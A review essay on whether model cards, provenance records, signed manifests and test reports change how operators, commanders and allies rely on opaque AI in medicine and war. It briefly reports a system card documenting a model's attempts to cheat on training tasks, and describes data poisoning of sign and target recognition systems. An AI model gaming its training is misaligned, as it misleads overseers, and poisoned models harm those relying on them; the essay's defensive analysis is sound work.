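# Do Model Documentation and Provenance Records Change Reliance on AI in Safety-Critical Settings?

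## What does reliance mean, and how could a document change it?

Model documentation is written information about a machine learning system as a whole, covering its purpose, training data, test results and known limits. Its forms include model cards (short structured summaries), provenance records (which trace a model and its data to their origins) and test reports. Machine learning systems now advise clinicians, pilots, soldiers and commanders who cannot see how the advice was produced, and some of these users distrust it. Proponents of documentation hope that a record of a system's origins and performance will give them better grounds for following or rejecting its advice.

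An operator or an assessor might use such a record. The operator, such as a radiologist reading a scan or a pilot receiving a warning, acts on the system's output. The assessor decides whether a hospital, airline or army may buy or deploy the system, and might never see its output.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Research on how people depend on machines began with autopilots, alarms and plant controllers. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation gave the field much of its vocabulary. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor and decide badly. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and it commonly starts with false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without allowing for how rare the danger is, so even a good sensor produces mostly false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers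 automate a job without regard for how well people can then do the rest of it.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), give examples of people relying too much on automation and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See centre their account on trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. In their words, trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An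 operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because the workload leaves no choice.

How much people trust an AI can differ from how much they rely on it. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had about 300 people predict which university students would drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Scores on a trust questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.25 with how often participants agreed with the AI, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Participants who knew little about the subject reported less trust than the others but followed the AI just as much. The difference was starker in interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), where students relied heavily on AI, which was available even at two in the morning, although they described it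 as inaccurate. They seldom turned to the human experts they trusted.

A document could raise trust scores without changing behaviour. Even a change in behaviour would not show that the document helped, because people can rely on a system more and make worse decisions. Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance directly and concluded that trust measures do not indicate whether reliance is appropriate. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results may not apply to surgeons or aircrew.

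The easiest measure of reliance, how often a person's decision matches the system's, overstates it because some matches would have occurred without any advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the system when the two disagree. Researchers observe this by asking for an answer, showing the advice and asking again. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) did this with 223 dermatologists, who classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the dermatologist switched in only 10% of cases. When the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the original answer in 86% of cases.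 The AI improved their accuracy by about one percentage point. These experienced professionals relied on the AI too little, and a document that persuaded them to follow it more might well have helped their patients.

### How decisions can improve while judgement gets worse

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. An operator sees each answer and either follows it or overrides it. Overriding a wrong answer produces a correct decision, since there are only two options. The operator then reads a document about the system and works through 100 more questions of a similar kind.

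| | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 18 (90%) |
| Gap between the two follow rates | 25 points | 5 points |
| Wrong answers caught | 10 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 10 = 70 | 76 + 2 = 78 |

Correct decisions rise from 70 to 78, but the operator has become worse at telling good advice from bad and now follows nearly all of it. Following all of it would have produced 80 correct decisions, so the operator still does worse than the system alone. If the document had raised the follow rate for right answers to 95% and kept that rate 25 points above the rate for wrong answers, there would have been 82.

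The gap is a slightly crude measure because it tends to shrink whenever both rates approach 100%. Signal detection theory avoids this problem by separating sensitivity (how well a person tells errors from sound answers) from the criterion (how much suspicion it takes before the person intervenes). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to the checking of AI-assisted work. The sensitivity measure, d′, is the difference between the two rates after each is converted to a position on the normal curve. In the example, d′ falls from 0.67 to 0.36, so judgement does get worse, and the criterion also shifts a long way towards acceptance.

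A laboratory study found a closely similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw the separate verdicts it gave from the photographs and from the technical specifications. When those two verdicts agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Accuracy rose by nearly four points, even though the gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice narrowed from about eight points to five. People treated agreement between the verdicts as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement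 was unrelated to whether the AI was right. A document might work differently from this interface display, but the arithmetic is the same. As Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, anything that makes people follow a mostly correct system more often can raise accuracy for that reason alone.

Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), would probably not consider this a bad trade. They object to grading reliance by outcome, since nobody knows the outcome when the decision is made, and they would call it appropriate to defer to the system whenever its expected performance is better than the person's. On that view, an operator who gets 70 right should rely more on a system that gets 80, so the document has served its purpose.

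That defence holds if acting on a wrong answer does less than twice the harm of rejecting a right one, because 16 of the 24 additional answers the operator now follows are right and 8 are wrong. A tool that sorts routine paperwork probably meets this condition. A tool that screens scans, and whose errors are mostly missed tumours, fails it if one missed tumour does more harm than two needless recalls.

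The second condition is that the system is right 80% of the time where the operator works. With the same follow rates, the new behaviour produces more correct decisions than the old only if the system's accuracy is above two in three. At 60%, the operator makes 65 correct decisions before reading the document and 61 after. In a hospital whose patients differ from those in the developer's tests, accuracy could fall below two in three unnoticed, because the operator, who is best placed to notice, has stopped checking. The change is most dangerous where an organisation counts on the operator as the last safeguard. Even at 80% accuracy, the operator now catches two errors instead of ten, and total accuracy doesn't show that drop.

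### Opaque models, documents and explanations

A model is opaque when its users cannot tell from its workings why it gave an output. The usual cause is complexity. A neural network computes its answer from millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted during training. No single weight corresponds to a reason a clinician would recognise, so even someone with full access to the weights would learn little about why the model gave its answer. Commercial secrecy and design can add to the opacity. The used-car AI, for example, merged photographs and specifications into one verdict, so a buyer who saw only that verdict could not know that the two had supported different verdicts. Lee and See recognised early that high performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand. They suggested that a simpler, less capable system might occasionally be better because people could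 judge when to rely on it.

An operator can learn about a model from explanations or from documentation. An explanation covers one output, for example by highlighting the features of a scan that most influenced the diagnosis. Documentation describes the whole system and is written before the case in hand exists, which limits what it can do. Mishra and colleagues note that a person needs cues that vary from case to case to follow advice on one occasion and override it on the next. A sentence such as "accuracy 80%" is the same for every patient. It can correct a mistaken general belief about the system, which Guo and colleagues treat as one source of bad decisions, and so change the operator's overall level of reliance. It cannot help with the other source they identify, the failure to tell which particular answers are bad.

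Documentation overcomes this limit when it describes conditions that the operator can recognise. Suppose 20 of the 100 cases are of a type that the document flags as unreliable, such as scans from an old machine. The system is right in only 8 of those but in 72 of the other 80. An operator who overrides the advice on the flagged scans and follows it everywhere else makes 84 correct decisions, compared with 80 for the system alone. A list of known failures can therefore help an operator more than an overall accuracy figure, provided the failures cluster in ways that people can see.

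Explanations are not necessarily effective, even though they are always specific to the case. In the used-car experiment, written explanations raised how often participants followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but how often they overrode wrong advice stayed about the same (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). Mishra and colleagues suggest this was because the explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict and added no new evidence about the car.

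### Routes from a document to a decision

The most obvious way for a document to change reliance is for the operator to read it. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who received a written description of an automated system's purpose began with high trust in it. A document can therefore set expectations before operators have seen the system perform, though experience will revise them. Lee and See also warn that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust, because people form trust partly by analogy and feeling, and seldom by calculation. In practice, the operator also has to read the document beforehand and remember the relevant limit when it applies.

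A document can also change decisions through the assessor, who may approve, restrict or refuse the system, even if the operator never reads the document. If an assessor barred the system from scans taken on the old machine, the operator would receive advice only on the other 80 cases, where it is right nine times in ten, and would make fewer mistakes without changing their habits. If the assessor refused the system, the operator could not rely on it at all. These effects depend on whether the assessor understands the document and has the authority to act on it, and they would not be detected by measuring operators' trust.

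A document could also change reliance in a third way, through training. Trainers can turn the limits it lists into practice cases, so that operators learn to recognise a flagged condition and don't have to recall a paragraph. Lee and See recommend teaching people about a system's expected reliability, mechanisms and intended use. They cite work by Masalonis in which training led air traffic controllers to match their trust in decision aids more closely to how the aids' reliability varied with the situation.

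Finally, a document can reassure people merely by existing. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession, and a model card required by a regulator might give people similar grounds to trust a system. The studies Lee and See review found that trust tends to rise when information is concrete, consistent and clearly organised, and that it often depends on surface features with no obvious link to what a system can do. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations with no useful content still increased trust. An operator who knows only that the paperwork is in order may check the system less, without having learned where it fails. Records of who opened the document would not reveal this effect, because operators need not read the document to be reassured by it.

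## Why do operators, commanders and allies distrust opaque machine learning systems?

Documentation can reduce distrust only if it gives people who distrust a system something they lack. An operator has no way to tell whether a given output is wrong. A commander has to defend a decision even though nobody can reconstruct the reasoning behind it, and an allied government may not have access to the data or the tests. Clinicians also ask for more transparency, but most of the research relevant to these three groups is military.

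### Operators

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), from the US Army War College, gives the example of a model that identifies enemy vehicles. Someone can check its answers afterwards and retrain it, but the operator may not know at the time whether an answer is right. Operators can draw on their experience with a model instead, but when targets are rare, that experience can discourage them from relying on it. Suppose a detector flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, and that 20 of the 2,000 objects in an area are military vehicles. It flags 19 of those and 99 other objects, so about five in six alarms are false. An operator who checks these alarms may well stop relying on the detector, even though a test report would correctly give its accuracy as 95%. A report that gave the expected share of false alarms for that area would be more useful. *Bending the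 Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) also cites research in which a past failure increased distrust even of systems that were normally very reliable.

Operators also answer for what they do with an output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. An operator who fires on a wrong recommendation therefore probably risks more blame than one who ignores a right one. Yet rejecting a correct output can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

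Horowitz and Kahn put 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden, in a mild version of the operator's position. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They did so in 23% of the rounds with advice. Since random advice on a two-way choice contradicts about half of all first answers, participants probably changed their answer in a little under half of the disagreements, more often than people who distrusted machines on principle would have.

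When the advice came from an AI, the estimated switching rate rose and then fell with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology and that more knowledge corrects this. The rates are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because they count switches to right and wrong answers alike.

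In place of a test report, the experiment also gave participants a very short description of the aid's testing. Some were told that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and others that its testing and training were still under way. The first description raised the rate of switching to the AI's answer by only 1.7 percentage points, about half the effect of a harder image. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the extra reliance was no more likely to be appropriate.

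Soldiers may use such a statement differently. Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier study. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the aid had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not. For the civilians, the two rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for skill at the task and background in AI. Training is a plausible reason, but the study could not separate its effect from the kind of person who goes to West Point, and the civilians took part in 2022, before chatbots became commonplace.

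Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of cases and civilians in 45.1%, but these figures probably overstate distrust. The paper describes the cases as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the cadets' percentage is based on 516. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, so a cadet who rightly kept a correct answer would appear to have rejected good advice. Küper and colleagues' study of dermatologists is firmer evidence that professionals can rely too little on AI.

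### Commanders

A commander may see only staff work that draws on a model's output, but still has to answer for the result. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) compares this position to General Sherman's in 1863, when Grant proposed to leave his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. Sherman thought the plan reckless but carried it out because he knew and trusted Grant. Commanders have no such history with a new model. Hill and Blair expect the problem to grow as AI improves, since the more original a plan is, the harder it is for an experienced officer to see why it should work. An explanation might not help, because a model can produce a plausible rationale that has little to do with how it reached the plan, and a commander in combat has no time to investigate. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders slowed down to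 question the logic of AI recommendations. Whether the delay did harm depends on whether the recommendations were good.

Pfaff gives the most specific account of where records would help a commander. When a system describes the present, as in targeting, maintenance or logistics, commanders can base their trust on the provenance and quality of its data, on validation and on its performance in different settings. Its output is either right or wrong, and tests on known cases show how often it is right. When a system proposes a plan or predicts what an enemy intends, Pfaff considers the same indicators "least helpful". Nobody can know beforehand whether the output is correct, and the outcome may not settle the question, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation.

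Pfaff would instead have commanders judge "fit", meaning whether the people, tools and data together detect what matters, produce plausible explanations and correct themselves after feedback. Commanders would repeat that judgement in every decision cycle, so no document written before deployment could contain it.

This argument is conceptual, has no data behind it, and probably draws the line in the wrong place. Judgements about the present or the future can be scored if there are enough comparable cases with known outcomes. If a system gives each of 200 engines a 70% chance of failing within a year, and about 140 fail, its probabilities are sound on average and a test report can include that result. There is no such series of cases for a single campaign plan, or for a one-off judgement about the present, such as whether a government has secretly decided to attack. Provenance can also count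 against a plan more easily than for it. A record showing that a planning model learned only from wargames between very different forces would be a good reason to set its advice aside, but a spotless record would leave the commander unsure whether the plan was wise.

Hill and Blair would base trust on agreement between models. Artillery crews fire only when independently calculated firing data match. Likewise, a recommendation would reach the commander only if several independently developed AIs converged on it. If the AIs disagreed, people would scrutinize the recommendation. The proposal's weak point is its assumption that the models are independent. Models trained on the same doctrine and wargames could share a mistake, and their agreement would then reassure the commander for no good reason, as agreement did in the used-car experiment. Provenance records could help by showing how much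 training data the models had in common.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what senior officers want through a survey experiment with students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses and cautions that this convenience sample does not represent the US military. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war. The scenarios varied nine features at random. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

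| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest instead of lowest number of civilian deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

Precision, which a test report could supply, and regulatory compliance, which an assessor could certify, each changed officers' trust by less than half a step. Civilian deaths changed it by more than a full step. The scenarios presented those deaths as known, but commanders can't know them in advance, so a document could only estimate them. In the comments, one officer wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems that left no human to hold accountable. Another would never fully trust AI, "no matter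 how good it is", and test results are unlikely to change that officer's mind. Officers who endorsed congressional approval of military AI also trusted it somewhat more, though this result was statistically weak. Lushenko suggests that political approval may shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong.

These results reflect attitudes to imagined technology that no participant had to rely on. The scenarios also concerned equipment used in battle, so Lushenko is inferring that the results apply to strategic advice.

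### Allies

Allies share commanders' doubts but have less information to settle them. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to strain both how coalitions fight and how they decide to fight.

Burden-sharing in an alliance suffers if only some members have AI. In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons or lacked the training to use them, so a few states did most of the fighting, which caused resentment. Lin-Greenberg expects the same resentment between members with AI and members without it. A state with no AI expertise would also struggle to judge a partner's system, however thorough its documentation.

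Interoperability, the ability of different forces to operate together, depends on shared data. The technical obstacles are considerable even within the US military, where drone video sits on separate networks in different formats and contractors own some of the data their equipment collects. Secrecy is a harder obstacle. States normally share finished intelligence reports, which leave out technical details about sources, but AI systems may need raw images and signals in bulk, and these can reveal what a state's sensors can and cannot detect. During the Vietnam War, the United States hesitated to share intelligence with South Vietnam, partly because officials feared that communist sympathisers would pass it on.

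The same secrecy makes provenance records less useful between allies. A full account of where a targeting model's training data came from would reveal the sources the owner most wants to protect. An ally is therefore likely to receive a version with few details, or an assurance that someone else has seen the full record.

Lin-Greenberg also describes how an enemy could exploit a shared system. Researchers have "poisoned" the training data of a program that reads road signs, so that it mistook stop signs for speed limit signs. An enemy who did this to a target recognition system could make it miss military vehicles or classify civilian buildings as military ones. Coalitions are especially exposed because an enemy can attack the member with the weakest defences, and the flawed data then spreads to the other members' operations. A provenance record would help investigators find which data to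 remove once somebody suspected a problem. Documentation of the coalition's own models would not help against another danger Lin-Greenberg describes, a faked video of an allied commander issuing orders.

Alliance decisions suffer because members have to bargain, which takes time. If an AI system detects that a rival is about to move missile launchers out of their garrisons, members may have to agree on a response before the launchers disperse. A government that doubts the warning could hold up the rest. Lin-Greenberg supports this concern with a 2018 survey in which 13% of respondents in Japan and 17% in South Korea trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey. But the survey asked the public about AI in general, and ministers with a classified briefing might react quite differently. The rest of the case draws on alliance theory and older technologies, and includes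 no example of an ally refusing to act on an AI's output. In Lushenko's experiment, American officers' trust did not depend on whether the other country using the technology was France, Israel, Russia or China, so an ally's adoption of a system may do little to increase trust in it.

### Project Maven, from distrust to mass use

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with machine learning. Two years later General Mike Holmes, head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, was not yet willing to rely on it, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Combat Commander Doesn't Trust Project Maven's Artificial Intelligence — Yet* (2019). Holmes compared the system to a three-year-old with an iPad, sorting pictures into "car" and "not car" while a parent looks over the child's shoulder. Lin-Greenberg mentions Holmes's reluctance in a discussion of opacity, but in the remarks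 Breaking Defense quotes, Holmes complained that Maven had not learned enough to work unchecked. Better performance, demonstrated in tests, would have answered that complaint, but an explanation of how the model worked would not have.

The caution looks justified. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of Maven in US operations in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the system had reduced it. These findings do not establish that Maven caused the increase, but they give no reason to think that Holmes should have trusted Maven sooner.

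By 2026 the situation had reversed. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up the selection of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, and that the system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. These figures do not measure trust, because officers whose older tools have gone may use Maven whatever they think of it, and the deputy defense secretary ordered the department in March to make it a formal, permanent programme.

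The war may also have produced a case of over-reliance on AI. On its first day, February 28, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, and that reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so AI's role remains uncertain. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a model card would probably not have prevented the strike, because it describes the model and not the age of the intelligence about a particular building. Recording the date and source of the intelligence with the target might have prevented it, if someone had time to read them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor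 that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets.

Documentation therefore has to address overtrust as well as distrust, and in some places distrust is no longer the main problem. Pfaff cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people are less alert when failures are rare. A test report that accurately shows high reliability could add to that danger by giving operators a reason to stop checking the system.

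### Distrust that a document cannot remove

Some distrust of these systems is a sensible response to how their suppliers behave. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, write from experience of Dutch defence research that companies often promise more than their systems can deliver in real operations. Developers also keep their methods secret to protect a commercial advantage, and an object detector's output often becomes harder to explain when conditions differ from those in training. A buyer who doubts such a company has little reason to believe a model card it wrote. Buyers would have their own evidence if, as Lindelauf and Meerveld propose, trusted government partners could audit the systems under contract and armed forces employed enough specialists to understand the results.

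Distrust also has organisational causes. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, drew on interviews with experts and users in defence, academia and industry. They concluded that sound data and interpretable models are not enough, and that trust within the wider organisation is the hardest part and arguably the most critical. They want changes to headquarters, training and careers, because command structures designed for an earlier period confine AI to old routines. A tool that fits badly with how a headquarters works will go unused even if its test results are excellent.

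Operators and commanders may also distrust opaque systems because they fear liability. *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023) argues that trust requires the military profession to develop its own knowledge of AI, including how AI affects a commander's responsibility. A document can describe a model's limits, but it cannot decide who will answer for a mistake, and it may make the fear worse. For example, an instruction to verify every target before a strike would put the blame on operators who, if Feldstein is right, have almost no time to do so.

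## What do model cards, provenance records and test reports contain, and what does each prove?

Most model documentation consists of a developer's statements about its own product. A buyer who doubts the developer needs to know which of those statements somebody else can check. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a file or document since its author signed it, and an outsider's test can show whether a performance claim is accurate, but many common formats offer neither kind of evidence.

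### Documents that developers write

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) lists the model card's nine sections.

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version, release date, type, licence, developer and contact |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and similar uses that are out of scope |
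| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments that affect performance |
| Metrics | The performance measures and how the developer calculated them |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training data | The training datasets, or at least the mix of groups in them |
| Quantitative analyses | Performance for each factor and combination of factors |
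| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable risks and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Any other concerns |

The quantitative analyses are probably the most useful section for an operator, because they could show that the model often fails under a condition the operator can recognise, such as the use of an old scanner. However, the main readers are developers deciding whether to reuse the model.

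Model cards fall short mostly because they leave information out. Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models, labels whatever text file the developer uploads a "Model Card", and Bhat and colleagues found that it did not check the contents. In a survey for Hugging Face's *User Studies*, eight people ranked the sections by which they would read first, and the one on bias, risks and limitations came second. They also ranked it among the hardest to write, which may help explain why so many developers leave it out.

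Datasheets do a similar job for data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where a datasheet accompanies each component. The people who assembled a dataset describe its history, upkeep and intended uses for developers who might train a model on it. Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models*, observe that people very often lose sight of the original source once a dataset becomes part of a model. A clinician using the model may therefore never see the datasheet, even though the data may come from patients very different from the clinician's own. Barclay and colleagues cite a review of AI in global health which found that training data rarely came only from the region where the system would operate.

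IBM researchers modelled FactSheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states on its own responsibility that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet covers a whole AI service, which may combine several models. In it, the supplier describes the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins for prospective customers. According to Bhat and colleagues, later work on FactSheets recommends that each organisation ask its own stakeholders what to include. This makes a FactSheet more relevant to its readers but less like a declaration of conformity, which depends on a fixed standard. If two suppliers choose different fields, a buyer cannot easily compare their FactSheets.

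Developers of the most capable general-purpose models publish longer documents called system cards, which also cover the safeguards around a model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared several from late 2025. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered the risks of letting the model act on its own and the model's attempts to cheat on its training tasks. Google's for Gemini 3 included training data, architecture and sustainability. Researchers, regulators and business customers can learn a good deal about general hazards from these documents. But a hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge letters would still have to find out for itself how often the summaries leave out a drug allergy.

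The Model Facts label is unusual because it is written for the operator. Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed it in 2020, using a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, as their example. On one page, it gives clinicians the model's name and version, a summary, its inputs and output, its validation results, directions for use, and warnings, including settings where they should not use the model. One page leaves little room for detail about subgroups, and the label becomes misleading if nobody revises it when the model or the patients change. US rules later required a longer list of 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools in certified health record software.

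### Bills of materials

A manufacturer's bill of materials lists the parts of a product. Software companies adopted the idea so they could quickly find every product containing a component with a newly discovered security flaw. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. According to Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, a model card mainly describes how a model behaves and what it is for, while an AI bill of materials organises information about the model's supply chain so software can read it. Typical fields are the model's name, version, supplier and licence, the model it derives from, its datasets, and links to code and papers.

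The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were first used for ordinary software and later added fields for AI. CycloneDX is a formal standard, ECMA-424, according to the references in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). A software tool usually fills in the fields, and a security team or an assessor normally reads them.

Barclay and colleagues built a provenance system for people who use a model. Data owners sign statements about the qualities of their datasets, and the developer records each contribution in a signed bill of materials. A web page called the AI Scrutineer then shows practitioners what went into the model and whether any of the datasets has since been discredited. A model card would show that a dataset had been discredited only if the card's author updated it. The AI Scrutineer can show only problems that somebody has found and recorded, and only in datasets that the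 developer listed.

### How hashes and signatures work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for models, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a completely different one. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No one knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given file's hash, so if two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

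A hash alone does not show where a file came from, because an attacker who replaced the model could also replace the published hash. A digital signature solves this problem with two mathematically linked keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature for given data, but anyone can check the signature with the public key.

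OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, has published a common format for signing models. The method, which Sigstore's *model_signing* and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* also describe, works as follows:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash for each file in the model, including its weights and settings.
2. The software writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
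3. The publisher signs the manifest with the private key. One signature covers the whole list, so a change to any listed file or hash will show up.
4. The hospital downloads the files, the manifest and the signature, and computes the hashes again.
5. The hospital compares its hashes with the manifest and checks the signature with the public key.
6. The hospital confirms that the key belongs to the vendor it expected.

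Checking who signed a model is easy to neglect, but it matters because an attacker can produce a valid signature with their own key. IBM's instructions therefore have users check that a particular IBM email identity signed the model, and the command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also requires users to enter the identity they expect.

Model signing is becoming more common. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, while IBM still describes signing as experimental. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the systems that download and run models do not yet enforce signature checks automatically, so someone has to set them up. Without that step, a hospital could run an altered model even though the vendor had signed the original.

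Even without tampering, the file a hospital runs may differ from the one the vendor signed, because engineers often "quantize" large models, storing their weights less precisely to save memory. This changes the weight files and therefore their hashes, so the original signature no longer covers them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* takes its title from this problem. The hospital would need a new signature from whoever made the smaller version and, ideally, new test results, because quantizing can also change some of the model's answers.

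Hashes can protect training data in the same way. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a provenance record that stores a dataset's hash so a developer can detect later tampering. If an attacker poisoned the data before the developer computed the hash, the check would still pass.

### A genuine model in the wrong hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a model that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its engineers follow all six steps and find that every hash matches, the signature is valid and the key belongs to the vendor. They now know that the files came from the vendor (origin) and have not changed since the vendor signed them (integrity).

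The vendor validated the model on outpatients, most of them under 60, who stood in front of a fixed X-ray machine. It found 90 of every 100 pneumonia cases. The hospital's patients are mostly over 75, and many are too ill to leave their beds, so staff use a portable machine that produces poorer images. There, the model finds only 70 of every 100 cases. The hospital's model file is bit-for-bit identical to the vendor's, but the model misses three times as many cases as the vendor's figure suggests.

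The signature check could not have revealed the problem, because it uses only the files and the keys. A good model card could have alerted the hospital to a possible problem, if the vendor had described its test patients and equipment and someone at the hospital had compared them with the hospital's own. The card could not have confirmed the problem, since the model might have performed just as well in older patients. To find out, the hospital would need to run the model on its own past X-rays, including perhaps 100 in which doctors had confirmed pneumonia. If the model found only 70 of those, chance would be very unlikely to explain the shortfall.

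Oke (2026), in *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, describes a similar failure, in which software authorized to read a patient's record passes the data to a model approved for a different population. Oke proposes linking the records and having software check them together at each step. In the example, the system could refuse to score a patient whose age was outside the model's approved range. Oke has not tested the full design, and it would depend on somebody having recorded the right population.

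### Test reports and safety cases

A useful test report identifies the exact version of the model, who ran the test and who paid for it. It describes the patients, sites and equipment the test data came from, and states whether the testers used old records or followed new patients. It gives error rates for the whole sample and for important groups, with a measure of uncertainty. If it also includes the hash of the tested model, a hospital can confirm that it runs the same file.

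A detection rate based on few cases is imprecise. If a vendor tests a model on 300 patients, 30 of whom have the disease, and the model detects 27 of those 30, the report can truthfully give a detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. An assessor who saw only the 90% figure might approve a model that misses about a quarter of cases.

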